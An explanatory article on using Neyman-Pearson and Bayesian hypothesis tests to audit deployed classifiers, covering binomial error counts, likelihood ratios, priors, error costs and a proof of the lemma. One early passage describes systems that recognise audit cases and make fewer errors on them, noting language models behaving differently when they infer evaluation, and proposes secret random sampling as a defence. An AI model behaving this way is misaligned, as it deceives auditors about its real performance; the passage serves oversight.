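# Neyman-Pearson tests for auditing a deployed classifier when its prior reliability and the costs of error are unknown

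## What does an audit of a deployed classifier have to decide?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will probably repay and those who probably will not, or X-ray images that look healthy and those that look suspicious. Before a classifier goes into use, its developer or an outside body usually measures how often it is right and certifies it at that accuracy. Its accuracy can fall after that. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) list changes in patients, clinical practice and equipment among the causes of declining performance in deployed medical classifiers. They also cite a review which found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In an audit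 of a deployed classifier, someone examines a sample of its recent decisions to judge whether it still performs as certified.

An auditor can reach that judgement with either of two classical tests. A Bayesian test requires two things that auditors often don't know, the probability before any checking that the classifier is reliable and the cost of each kind of wrong verdict. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) gives a test that requires neither. The auditor sets the highest tolerable probability of a false alarm and, within that limit, uses the rule most likely to catch a degraded classifier. Both tests need a sample, two competing claims about the classifier's accuracy, and a formula for the probability of each result under each claim.

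### The sample

The auditor draws a random audit sample of n cases from the classifier's live decisions and finds the correct label for each, by asking experts or waiting for the outcome. The classifier got K of these cases right and E = n − K wrong. The auditor uses E to decide whether to flag the classifier or pass it.

Suppose the certified accuracy is 0.95 and the auditor can afford 100 labels. The number is small because labels are expensive. Dolin and colleagues point out that after deployment, labels often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. If labels were free, the auditor could check every decision and wouldn't need a test.

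The audit's result depends on how the auditor picks the 100 cases. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, insist on independent random draws from the domain in which people will use the system. They reject fixed test sets for certification because knowledge of a fixed set can leak into training and distort the measurement. Drawing from live decisions also guards against a system that recognises audit cases and makes fewer errors on them. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, gives a formula for this effect. If a system with a true error rate of r recognises a share d of the audit cases and cuts its error rate on those by a fraction ε, the auditor will measure an error rate of r(1 − dε) on average. So a classifier with a true error rate of 10% that recognises every audit case, and errs half as often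 on them, looks like one with an error rate of 5%. A credit-scoring model is unlikely to do this, but language models have behaved differently when they could infer that they were being evaluated. deVadoss proposes that the auditor choose the cases at random before they arrive, keep the choice secret, and establish the correct outcomes only afterwards.

### Two hypotheses and four outcomes

The auditor has to decide between two hypotheses about the classifier's accuracy. The null hypothesis is that the classifier is reliable and its accuracy is still p0 = 0.95. The alternative is that it has degraded and its accuracy is p1 = 0.90. The auditor keeps the null hypothesis unless the data are strong evidence against it.

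Both are what Neyman and Pearson call simple hypotheses, meaning that each one fixes the probability of every possible result. "The accuracy has fallen below 0.95" would be a composite hypothesis, because it covers both 0.94 and 0.60, and the probability of, say, nine errors is very different in the two cases. A real classifier's accuracy may be neither 0.95 nor 0.90. The auditor chooses 0.90 by judging which drop is worth catching. Dolin and colleagues similarly ask the user to set a margin of acceptable degradation, which in medicine should reflect a clinically meaningful loss, but their hypotheses are composite (a loss within the margin against a loss beyond it). Using two single values is a simplification that lets the auditor compute every probability in the problem.

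Treating an audit this way has become common in recent papers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) casts AI audits in general as hypothesis tests and compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, here a presumption of compliance. An auditor can also presume the opposite, as deVadoss does, which shifts the burden of proof to the classifier's side. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) treats continuous monitoring as a test. The null hypothesis is that the average loss since deployment has never exceeded its original level by more than a set tolerance, and the test caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) is even closer to the audit of 100 cases. To detect gateways that serve customers a different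 language model from the one they ordered, it counts suspicious responses and applies a one-sided binomial test to the count.

With two possible states of the classifier and two possible verdicts, there are four outcomes:

| | Classifier is reliable (accuracy 0.95) | Classifier is degraded (accuracy 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor flags it** | False alarm, or type I error. Probability: the size of the test | Correct detection. Probability: the power of the test |
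| **Auditor passes it** | Correct pass. Probability: 1 − size | Miss, or type II error. Probability: 1 − power |

The size of a test is the probability that the auditor flags the classifier when it is reliable, and its power is the probability that the auditor flags it when it is degraded. *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses* (Dudley, 2003) defines both terms this way for any pair of simple hypotheses. The significance level, α, is the maximum false-alarm probability the auditor will allow, set before seeing the data. People often use "size" and "significance level" interchangeably, but a test with a size below 0.05 still satisfies α = 0.05, as does one with a size of exactly 0.05.

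The probabilities in each column of the table add up to one, but those in each row do not. A size of 0.05 means that about five in 100 audits of reliable classifiers end in a flag. It does not mean that 5% of flagged classifiers are reliable, because that share also depends on what proportion of all audited classifiers are reliable, which is not in the table.

With a limited sample, an auditor cannot reduce both kinds of error to zero. An auditor who passes every classifier never raises a false alarm but misses every degraded one. Neyman and Pearson compare this to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction, which raises the question of whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. In their view, mathematics can show how to control and minimise the two risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them. They see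 a test as a rule of behaviour that keeps its user from being wrong too often in the long run, and do not think it can show whether a particular hypothesis is true.

### A namesake: Neyman-Pearson classification

In machine learning, "Neyman-Pearson classification" is a way of building a classifier. It is easy to confuse with a Neyman-Pearson audit because both use the terms type I error, type II error and α. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, describe its aim as minimising the type II error rate under a limit on the type I error rate, where an error is the wrong label on a single case. In disease screening, a type I error could be labelling a healthy person as ill, whereas in an audit it is flagging a sound classifier.

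*Statistical Hypothesis Testing Versus Machine-Learning Binary Classification* (Li and Tong, 2020) distinguishes testing from classification by how many cases go into one decision. A classifier makes a decision for every case, while a test makes one decision from a whole sample, so the audit's 100 labelled cases produce a single verdict. Another difference is that a classifier's developer can learn a rule from training cases with known answers, whereas no auditor has a set of past audits labelled by whether the classifier had really degraded.

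Neyman-Pearson classification and the Neyman-Pearson test share a name because they rest on the same lemma. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) uses the lemma to show that, if the distributions of the two classes were known, the best classifier under an error limit would compare the ratio of their densities with a threshold. In practice a developer has to learn the classifier from data, and it may exceed the limit. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, finds that a standard learning method fails to reach its target accuracy for the protected class even on average. A classifier trained in the Neyman-Pearson manner is therefore as suitable for an audit as any other.

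### Why the error count is binomial

The audit scores each wrong decision in its sample as 1 and each right one as 0. Each score is then a random variable with two values, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the probability of a 1 is the classifier's true error rate. If the classifier's accuracy is p, its error rate is 1 − p.

It may seem odd to give every case the same chance of error when some cases are plainly harder than others. But the auditor draws the cases at random, and before the draw nobody knows whether the next one will be hard. Suppose 80% of a classifier's cases are easy, with an error rate of 2.5%, and 20% are hard, with an error rate of 15%. A case drawn at random then goes wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.05. What the model does require is that this average stays constant over the period of the audit and that the cases are independent,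 so that an error on one leaves the probability of an error on the next unchanged. (Batches of near-identical cases would break the second condition.)

Given independence, probabilities multiply. One particular sequence of n results with e errors in it has probability (1 − p)^e × p^(n − e), whatever the order of the errors. The auditor only cares about how many there are, so the probabilities of all the sequences with e errors have to be added together, and there are C(n, e) = n! / (e! (n − e)!) of them. This gives the binomial distribution:

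P(E = e) = C(n, e) × (1 − p)^e × p^(n − e)

Nine errors can be arranged among 100 cases in about 1.9 trillion ways. If the classifier is reliable, with an error rate of 0.05, each arrangement has a probability of 0.05^9 × 0.95^91, or roughly 1.8 in 100 trillion. Multiplying this by the number of arrangements gives a 0.035 probability of exactly nine errors. If the classifier is degraded, with an error rate of 0.10, the same calculation gives 0.130.

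A reliable classifier makes five errors per 100 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, while a degraded one makes ten, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The two distributions overlap heavily. For instance, about 11% of audits of reliable classifiers and 9% of audits of degraded ones find seven errors, so an auditor who finds seven has learned very little about whether the classifier is degraded.

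### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, Λ, measures how much an auditor has learned. It is the probability of the audit result if the classifier is degraded, divided by its probability if it is reliable. The factor C(n, e) appears in both and cancels:

Λ = ((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))^E × (p1 / p0)^(n − E) = (0.10 / 0.05)^E × (0.90 / 0.95)^(100 − E)

Λ starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 2, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.947. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) build the same kind of product case by case to test whether an AI system falls short of a target accuracy on some group of inputs. Their product has the target accuracy in the denominator and a somewhat lower accuracy in the numerator.

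An error changes Λ much more than a correct answer does, because errors are rare under either hypothesis. It takes about thirteen correct answers to cancel one error. In a fixed sample of 100, each additional error also replaces a correct answer, so increasing E by one multiplies Λ by 2 / 0.947, or about 2.11.

| Errors (E) | Probability if reliable | Probability if degraded | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
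| 4 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.180 | 0.034 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.106 | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.065 | 0.115 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 0.035 | 0.130 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.132 | 7.9 |
| 11 | 0.007 | 0.120 | 16.7 |
| 12 | 0.003 | 0.099 | 35.2 |

Because Λ rises with every additional error, flagging the classifier when Λ is large enough is the same as flagging it when it makes enough errors. The smallest number of errors at which the auditor flags it is the critical value, and choosing a test means choosing that number.

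Suppose the auditor flags a classifier that makes 8 or more errors, 8 being the first count that is more probable for a degraded classifier than for a reliable one. Summing the binomial probabilities from 8 upwards gives this test a size of 0.128 and a power of 0.794, so it would flag about one reliable classifier in eight and miss about one degraded classifier in five. Its size is well over a false-alarm limit of 0.05, and a threshold of Λ = 1 has no particular merit anyway. Dudley warns against always preferring the hypothesis under which the data are more probable, using disease testing as the example. A false positive leads to further tests or needless treatment, but an overlooked disease may do the patient far more harm, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence than an even ratio.

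## What must a Bayesian test know before it can decide?

An auditor may have reason to set the threshold somewhere other than Λ = 1 if one error is more harmful than the other, or if degradation is rare. When nearly all classifiers stay reliable, the auditor should demand stronger evidence before flagging one. In a Bayesian test, the auditor combines both considerations in a single threshold, η, and flags the classifier if Λ exceeds it. To compute η, the auditor needs the prior reliability π0, which is the probability before the audit that the classifier is reliable, and a cost for each of the four possible outcomes.

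### The expected cost of each verdict

Van Trees (2001), in *Classical Detection and Estimation Theory*, writes each cost as a C with two subscripts, the first for the verdict and the second for the truth. If 1 stands for "flag" or "degraded" and 0 for "pass" or "reliable", the costs in an audit are:

- C10, the cost of a false alarm. The operator takes a sound classifier out of service, and staff do its work by hand while someone looks for a fault that isn't there.
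- C01, the cost of a miss. The classifier stays in use and makes twice as many errors as its certificate allows, until somebody notices.
- C11, the cost of a correct detection, such as the price of retraining the classifier.
- C00, the cost of a correct pass, which is usually nothing.

All four costs have to be in the same unit, which can be money or anything else. Labeling costs the same whatever the verdict, so the auditor can ignore that cost. The derivation also assumes that a wrong verdict costs more than a right one, so C10 > C00 and C01 > C11.

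Suppose the audit finds e errors. Write f0(e) for the probability of that result if the classifier is reliable and f1(e) for its probability if the classifier is degraded, both from the binomial formula. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each hypothesis after the audit:

P(reliable | e) = π0 f0(e) / [π0 f0(e) + (1 − π0) f1(e)]

P(degraded | e) = (1 − π0) f1(e) / [π0 f0(e) + (1 − π0) f1(e)]

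With a prior reliability of 0.8, nine errors in 100 cases make the probability of degradation 48%, and ten errors make it 66%. The auditor uses these probabilities to work out what each verdict would cost on average:

Expected cost of flagging = C10 × P(reliable | e) + C11 × P(degraded | e)

Expected cost of passing = C00 × P(reliable | e) + C01 × P(degraded | e)

Flagging is cheaper when

(C01 − C11) × P(degraded | e) > (C10 − C00) × P(reliable | e)

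The two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. Dividing both sides by f0(e) and by the remaining constants leaves f1(e) / f0(e) on the left, which is the likelihood ratio. So the auditor flags the classifier if

Λ > η, where η = π0 (C10 − C00) / [(1 − π0)(C01 − C11)]

MIT's *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015) covers the simpler case in which correct verdicts cost nothing. The threshold is then η = [π0 / (1 − π0)] × (C10 / C01), the prior odds that the classifier is reliable multiplied by the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss. The auditor doesn't have to estimate the two costs separately, because only their ratio matters.

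The rule can also be stated in terms of probabilities. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) consider an auditor deciding which employers to investigate for discrimination. They show that the auditor should investigate when the probability of guilt exceeds the cost of a false accusation divided by the sum of the two error costs, and they describe this as an economic definition of "reasonable doubt". With equal costs the threshold is one half, which is why an auditor with a prior of 0.8 passes a classifier with nine errors and flags one with ten.

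If the prior and the costs are right, no other test based on the same sample has a lower expected cost, because the rule picks the verdict with the lower expected cost for every possible result. Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, derives the same test by starting from the total expected cost and assigning each result to the verdict that adds less to it. With a prior of 0.8 and equal costs, flagging at ten errors has an expected cost of 0.113 per audit, where one wrong verdict costs 1. Flagging at nine has an expected cost of 0.115, and flagging at eleven 0.126.

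### How far the verdict depends on the inputs

Suppose three auditors examine the same 100 labelled cases. They agree on Λ but not on the prior or the costs:

| Prior reliability | Costs | η | Flags at | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Equal | 4 | 10 errors | 0.028 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | Equal | 19 | 12 errors | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | A miss costs ten times as much | 0.1 | 5 errors | 0.56 | 0.98 |

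If the audit finds ten errors, the auditor with a prior of 0.95 passes the classifier and the other two flag it. If it finds seven, only the auditor who considers misses very costly flags it. That auditor flags any classifier that makes at least five errors, which is the average for a reliable one, and so flags more than half of all reliable classifiers. This is the right policy given that auditor's prior and error costs, even though it looks like a poor test of reliability. Its average cost per audit is 0.40 times the cost of a false alarm, compared with 2.27 times if the auditor waited for ten errors.

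Rough estimates of the prior and the costs are sometimes good enough. Each additional error more than doubles Λ, so a modest change in η often leaves the critical value unchanged. With equal costs, any prior between 0.79 and 0.88 leads to flagging at ten errors. The critical value is much more sensitive to the prior when the prior is close to one, because the odds grow quickly there. Raising the prior from 0.95 to 0.99 increases η from 19 to 99 and the critical value from 12 to 14, and reduces the power from 0.30 to 0.12. An auditor would need a lot of evidence to tell whether 95% or 99% of classifiers stay reliable.

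Van Trees also shows how a wrong prior raises the expected cost. Once the auditor has chosen a critical value, the size and power are fixed, so the expected cost is a linear function of the true prior. It is never lower than the expected cost of the test the auditor would have chosen knowing the true prior. Suppose that an auditor with equal costs assumes a prior of 0.95 and flags at twelve errors, but only half of such classifiers are still reliable. The expected cost is then 0.35 per audit, about twice the 0.17 from flagging at eight errors, which is the right choice for a prior of 0.5. The opposite mistake is proportionally worse, since assuming 0.5 when the true prior is 0.95 more than triples the expected cost, from 0.039 to 0.132.

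An auditor who knows only a range for the prior can check whether the verdict is the same across that range. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, take a related approach to a different unknown, the proportion of a clinical classifier's future patients who are ill. They score the classifier by its average performance over a range of plausible proportions, weighting errors by their cost.

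### A prior on two accuracies or on all of them

For a single audit, an auditor who is unsure of π0 needs only its average value, because the expected cost at any given critical value is linear in π0. An auditor who thinks 0.7 and 0.9 are equally plausible should use 0.8.

The prior also doesn't affect Λ, which depends only on the data and the two accuracies, 0.95 and 0.90. Van Trees considers this very useful in practice, because engineers can build the whole apparatus for computing Λ and leave the threshold η adjustable. An auditor could likewise publish a Λ of 7.9 and let each reader compare it with their own threshold.

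This separation no longer holds if the auditor replaces the two fixed accuracies with a prior over all possible accuracies. Suppose a financial auditor checks 100 items in a company's accounts, finds one error, and wants to know whether the overall error rate is below 5%. "Below 5%" and "5% or more" are both composite hypotheses. To compare them, a Bayesian auditor averages the probability of the data over the error rates within each hypothesis, weighted by the prior. The ratio of the two averages is the Bayes factor. With a flat prior, under which every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the Bayes factor in favour of "below 5%" is just over 515. With a prior that gives each hypothesis a probability of one half and favours low error rates, it is 47.

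Both calculations use the same data, but the flat prior gives a larger Bayes factor because it spreads "5% or more" over error rates such as 40% and 80%. At those rates, finding only one error in 100 items is practically impossible, which lowers the average probability of the data under that hypothesis. The auditor with the flat prior still ends up slightly less confident, because that prior gives "below 5%" a probability of only 5% to begin with. The audit raises this probability to 96%, while it raises the other auditor's from 50% to 98%.

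Both would accept the accounts, so the choice of prior does not change the decision here. It matters more when the evidence is weaker. With three errors instead of one, the Bayes factor is 57 under the flat prior and 4.7 under the other, so an auditor who required at least 10 would accept the accounts only under the flat prior. A classifier auditor who tested "accuracy below 0.95" in this way would have the same difficulty, and would also have to choose η.

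### When an auditor can estimate the prior

The Bayesian test works best when the auditor has many comparable cases to learn from, as Kline and Walters do. Their data come from experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications, some with distinctively white names and some with distinctively black ones, to many job vacancies. Each vacancy received only a handful of applications, too few to judge an employer on. But Kline and Walters use the experiments as a whole to estimate how common discrimination is, and from that they form a prior for each employer.

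An employer receives applications from two white and two black applicants and calls back only the two white ones. If an employer who doesn't discriminate calls back two of the four, the probability of choosing exactly those two is one in six. For one experiment, Kline and Walters put the probability that an employer with this callback record doesn't discriminate at no more than 27%. For a later experiment, on recent college graduates, the upper bound is 15%. The bounds differ for the same callbacks because they also depend on the other employers in each experiment.

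They also compare their rule with an ordinary significance test. By their preferred estimate, 17% of employers discriminate by race. With ten applications per job, the Bayesian rule would catch about 7% of these while accusing fewer than 0.2% of the rest. Investigating every employer with a p-value below 0.01 would produce many more accusations, most of them false. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the employer is innocent.)

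If 99% of classifiers are reliable and the auditor flags any that make at least ten errors, 84% of the flags will be false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is only 0.028. A Bayesian auditor with equal costs would wait for 14 errors before flagging, and 27% of the flags would be false alarms. That auditor would catch far fewer degraded classifiers, but if the prior and the costs are right, catching more would not be worth the additional false alarms.

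### Why the prior is often missing

According to *Neyman-Pearson Detectors* (Nowak, 2011), the costs can be chosen by judgement, but the prior probabilities have to be known, and often nobody knows them precisely. MIT's example of a usable prior is the prevalence of a disease in the patient's population. For a classifier, the equivalent would be a record of how many had degraded among a large number of similar classifiers in similar use. Few such records can exist if surveillance after deployment is as rare as the review cited by Dolin and colleagues suggests. A hospital with a single X-ray classifier could look at other hospitals, but their scanners and patients are different, and their classifiers may degrade at a different rate.

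Even good data on past reliability may not help predict a new fault. If a lender begins to take applications from another country, the share of credit models that stayed reliable in earlier years has little bearing on whether the current one will. Audits often follow such a change, so auditors often need an estimate of prior reliability when the old figure is least useful.

Drbohlav, Matas and Hlaváč (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Methods*, go further and argue that in some problems the prior does not exist. Their example is an aircraft that could belong to one's own side or to the enemy. Engineers can estimate how each type of plane will appear on a sensor, but the probability that the plane is hostile has no meaning, because its arrival isn't a random event. The same could be true of a gateway that serves a cheaper language model than the one its customers ordered, because somebody decided to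 make the switch and that decision has no stable frequency. Neyman and Pearson were addressing this general problem when they asked in what sense a test could be independent of prior probabilities.

A Bayesian can reply that a prior is a degree of belief and not a frequency, so every auditor has one. On that reading the test still minimises expected cost, but the expectation depends on the auditor's own beliefs, and a vendor who began with a different belief has no reason to accept the verdict. This is tolerable when a company checks its own classifier, but harder to defend when the audit is supposed to bind other people.

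### Whose costs?

A false alarm mostly hurts the vendor, who loses business, and the operator, who has to manage without the classifier, whereas a miss mostly hurts the patients or loan applicants whose cases the classifier gets wrong. To compute η, someone has to measure both kinds of harm on the same scale. Drbohlav and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, and ask what penalty in a medical diagnosis task could represent a patient's death on the same scale as the price of medicines and staff time.

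In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to make this comparison for cancer screening. Participants chose between a standard bowel scan and one that would find more cancers but raise more false alarms. The median professional would accept 1,250 additional false positives to find one more cancer. The median patient would accept 4,250, the most the researchers offered, so the true figure may be higher. Replacing the professionals' ratio with the patients' would divide η by 3.4, enough to lower the critical value in the audit of 100 cases by one or two errors.

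Estimates from different studies are even further apart. Participants in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* accepted 205 additional false positives per life saved. The same paper cites an estimate of about 48 for breast cancer, and a survey in which 37% of women would tolerate 10,000. Some of this variation must come from differences in the questions and the diseases, but an auditor still needs one number.

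Many people may not have a cost ratio. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, gave 1,018 people in the UK a series of choices between screening programmes with different benefits and harms. Only about a quarter weighed benefits against harms. Around two thirds focused on the deaths prevented, and the model fitted to their choices predicts that they would probably choose screening even if it brought only harms, a preference that no finite cost ratio describes well.

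The parties to an audit may also disagree about both the prior and the costs. TU Berlin's *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC* describes priors in many engineering problems as "unavailable or contested", and a vendor has an interest in contesting them. Suppose the vendor puts the prior reliability at 0.95 and considers a false alarm twice as costly as a miss, which makes η = 38. The regulator puts it at 0.8 and considers a miss four times as costly as a false alarm, so η = 1. The vendor would flag the classifier at 13 or more errors and the regulator at 8 or more. If the classifier has degraded, the audit has a 60% chance of finding 8 to 12 errors, in which case the two will disagree about the verdict.

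Drug regulators have a procedure for such disputes. In draft guidance summarized in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the FDA tells companies to specify and justify their prior, explain how it affects the results, and submit the details before the trial begins. A company can set its threshold without reference to the false-alarm rate only if the FDA agrees (Ji, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, 2026).

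Ji regards explicit priors as an advantage because they expose disagreements and let each side test the other's assumptions. Conventional trial planning also depends on guesses about the size of an effect, and those are harder to spot. The audit depends on such a guess too, since the choice of 0.90 as the degraded accuracy is a judgement that a vendor could dispute. But if the vendor and the regulator still disagree after stating their priors and costs, Bayes' theorem does not determine whose η to use.

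## Why can a limit on false alarms replace priors and costs?

A vendor and a regulator who cannot agree on η may still agree on how often an audit should be allowed to flag a classifier that has nothing wrong with it. The false-alarm rate of a proposed test depends only on the certified accuracy, the sample size and the rule for flagging, so both sides can calculate it and get the same answer. A Neyman-Pearson test requires them to agree on a limit on that rate, α, instead of η.

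### The constrained problem

Write x for a complete audit result, meaning the full list of which of the 100 decisions were right and which were wrong. A test is a function φ that gives each x a probability of flagging. Usually φ(x) is 1 or 0, but the auditor may also let a weighted coin decide, and then it lies in between. With f0 and f1 as before, but now for complete results instead of error counts, summing over all possible results gives

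Size of φ = Σ φ(x) f0(x)

Power of φ = Σ φ(x) f1(x)

and the auditor's problem is to

maximise Σ φ(x) f1(x), subject to Σ φ(x) f0(x) ≤ α

Neither π0 nor any of the four costs appears here. Each sum is calculated as if one hypothesis were true, so how often classifiers degrade doesn't affect it. The auditor has to supply the two accuracies and α. Nowak remarks that setting the highest tolerable rate for one kind of error is sometimes more natural than assigning costs to both.

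An auditor can choose from many tests, because a rule may use the order of the errors as well as their number. For example, a test that flags any classifier that gets three cases in a row wrong will flag about 1.2% of reliable classifiers and 8.5% of degraded ones. Flagging at eleven or more errors has a slightly lower false-alarm rate, 1.1%, and catches 42% of degraded classifiers. This comparison would change if errors came in bursts, because the cases would not be independent. The auditor needs a test that catches at least as many degraded classifiers as any other rule with the same limit on false alarms.

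### The 1933 paper

Neyman and Pearson begin with a disagreement between two French mathematicians, Joseph Bertrand and Émile Borel. Bertrand had discussed whether a group of stars that look close together forms a real system. The usual method was to calculate how probable such a grouping would be by chance, and to reject chance as the explanation if the probability was tiny. Bertrand thought no test of this kind could be reliable, but Borel thought one could be if it tested a suitably remarkable feature of the data.

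Neyman and Pearson suspected that Bertrand and Borel were answering different questions. They thought Bertrand was right about judging one particular group of stars, and Borel about rules for long-run use. But a rule has to be based on some feature, and they thought statisticians had often chosen theirs by "a happy intuition". The false-alarm rate doesn't help with this choice, since one can set it to 1% for almost any feature by moving the cut-off. A test based on a good feature misses less often than one based on a poor feature when a specific alternative is true.

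One of Neyman and Pearson's examples tests whether the standard deviation of a normal distribution with a known mean has increased, using five measurements. A statistician can measure the scatter around the known mean or around the average of the five measurements. If both tests have a false-alarm rate of 1% and the standard deviation has doubled, the test that uses the known mean misses the change 42% of the time, and the other misses it 49% of the time. Neyman and Pearson thought it likely that people had often used the worse test.

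Neyman later recalled that he and Pearson had spent about five years working out how to pose the problem. One evening in Warsaw, he realised that he should minimise the probability of a miss subject to a limit on the probability of a false alarm. This gave him a problem in the calculus of variations, and probably a simple one.

### Spending a false-alarm budget

Flagging a result x adds f0(x) to the false alarm rate and f1(x) to the power. To get the most power while keeping the false alarm rate within the limit α, the auditor should flag the results that add the most power per unit of false alarm. These are the results with the highest likelihood ratio, Λ(x) = f1(x) / f0(x). So the auditor ranks the possible results by Λ and flags from the top down until the false alarm rate reaches α.

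In the audit of 100 cases, the results with the most errors are at the top of the list. Flagging at twelve or more errors gives a false-alarm probability of 0.004 and a power of 0.30. Including results with eleven errors adds 0.007 to the false-alarm probability and 0.12 to the power. Including ten adds 0.017 and 0.13, and including nine would add 0.035 and 0.13, so with α = 0.05 the test reaches its limit partway through the results with nine errors.

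The auditor should rank results by the ratio of the two probabilities, even though the difference, f1(x) − f0(x), also measures how far they disagree. *The Shadow Price of Power*, a 2009 note, explains why with an argument from economics. It treats power as a benefit and false alarms as a cost with a price attached, and adds results to the flagged set as long as each one adds more benefit than cost. The auditor therefore flags x if f1(x) exceeds the price times f0(x), which means the ratio f1(x)/f0(x) must exceed the price.

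Ranking error counts by the difference between the two probabilities can put two counts almost level even when they add very different amounts to the false-alarm probability. The difference is 0.050 for eight errors and 0.051 for fourteen, but flagging at exactly eight errors adds 0.065 to the false-alarm probability, more than the entire limit, whereas flagging at exactly fourteen adds 0.0003.

### The lemma

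The Neyman-Pearson lemma turns this shopping rule into a theorem. For any α between 0 and 1, consider the test φ* that

- flags the classifier if Λ(x) > k,
- passes it if Λ(x) < k,
- flags it with probability γ if Λ(x) = k,

where k and γ are chosen to make the size exactly α. Such a k and γ always exist. No test whose size is at most α has greater power than φ*. And any test within the limit that equals φ* in power must give the same verdicts as φ* wherever Λ(x) differs from k, except perhaps on results that have no chance of occurring.

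To find k, start with a very high threshold, which flags nothing, and lower it. The probability that a reliable classifier exceeds the threshold rises as the threshold falls, and it rises in jumps if many results share the same Λ. Stop at the value of k where flagging everything above k stays within α but flagging everything at or above k would reach or pass it. Rigollet and Tong (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, give the borderline probability that uses up what is left:

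γ = [α − P0(Λ > k)] / P0(Λ = k)

P0 is the probability when the classifier is reliable. The numerator is the false-alarm probability still available under the limit, and the denominator is the false-alarm probability that flagging every borderline result would add. γ matters in an audit because all results with nine errors have the same Λ. With continuous measurements, the probability that Λ exactly equals k is normally zero, so γ has no effect.

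The lemma also applies if an auditor doesn't want to randomize. Flagging at ten or more errors is a test of this form with γ = 0 and a size of 0.028, so it is the most powerful of all tests with a size of 0.028 or less.

### The proof

Let φ be any rival test that respects the limit. It may use the order of the errors, toss coins or ignore half the sample. For each possible result x, compare it with φ* by forming the product

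[φ*(x) − φ(x)] × [f1(x) − k f0(x)]

The first bracket is the probability that φ* flags this result minus the probability that the rival does. The second is positive if Λ(x) is above k, negative if it is below, and zero if they are equal.

This product is never negative. If Λ(x) > k, the second bracket is positive, and the first is zero or more because φ*(x) = 1 and no probability exceeds 1. If Λ(x) < k, the second bracket is negative, and the first is zero or less because φ*(x) = 0. If Λ(x) = k, the second bracket is zero, so the product is zero.

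Since no single product is negative, neither is their sum over all results. (For continuous data an integral replaces the sum.) Multiplying out the brackets gives four sums, each of which is the size or the power of one of the tests:

[Power of φ* − power of φ] − k × [size of φ* − size of φ] ≥ 0

The size of φ* is α, so

Power of φ* ≥ power of φ + k × (α − size of φ)

The rival's size is at most α, so the last term can't be negative. The power of φ* is therefore at least as great as the rival's, as required. If the two powers are equal, every product must be zero, so the rival must agree with φ* wherever Λ(x) ≠ k.

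The inequality also implies that if a rival test's false-alarm rate is below the limit, its power is lower than the Neyman-Pearson test's by at least k times the gap between that rate and the limit.

Neyman and Pearson proved the result differently, for continuous data. They compared their set of flagged results with any other set that has the same probability of a false alarm, and removed the results common to both. The remaining parts have equal probability under the null hypothesis. But every result left in their set has a Λ of at least the threshold, while every result left in the other set has a lower Λ, so their set has the greater probability under the alternative.

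The argument also shows that the auditor does not need to specify the degraded accuracy p1 in this audit. Λ rises with the number of errors for any p1 below 0.95, not just for 0.90, so the ranking of results is the same for all of them. Each result's contribution to the false-alarm rate depends only on p0. Flagging the results with the most errors first, until the false-alarm limit is reached, therefore gives the same test whichever p1 the auditor has in mind. The test's power does depend on p1. Flagging at ten or more errors detects a classifier whose accuracy has fallen to 0.85 about 94% of the time, but one that has fallen to 0.93 only 16% of the time.

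Neyman and Pearson concluded that, in problems like this one, even exact knowledge of the prior probabilities of the alternatives could not improve the test. This is true for a given α. Knowing that a fall to 0.85 is more common than a fall to 0.90 would not change which results to flag first, but it could change how large α should be, as could knowing π0.

### Why the multiplier can stand in for η

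The Bayesian test also flags when Λ exceeds a number, and this is no coincidence. A standard way to maximise something under a limit is to drop the limit and charge for whatever it restricts. Mathematicians call the charge a Lagrange multiplier, λ. With a charge on false alarms, the auditor maximises

Power − λ × (size − α) = Σ φ(x) [f1(x) − λ f0(x)] + λα

The last term is the same for every test. Without the limit, the auditor can settle each result separately, by flagging x if its bracket is positive and passing it if the bracket is negative. The bracket is positive exactly when Λ(x) > λ. (Neyman and Pearson put the multiplier on power instead of on false alarms, so their constant is the inverse of this one.)

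Now take the Bayesian auditor, and write the expected cost of a whole test in terms of its size and power:

Expected cost = constant + π0 (C10 − C00) × size − (1 − π0)(C01 − C11) × power

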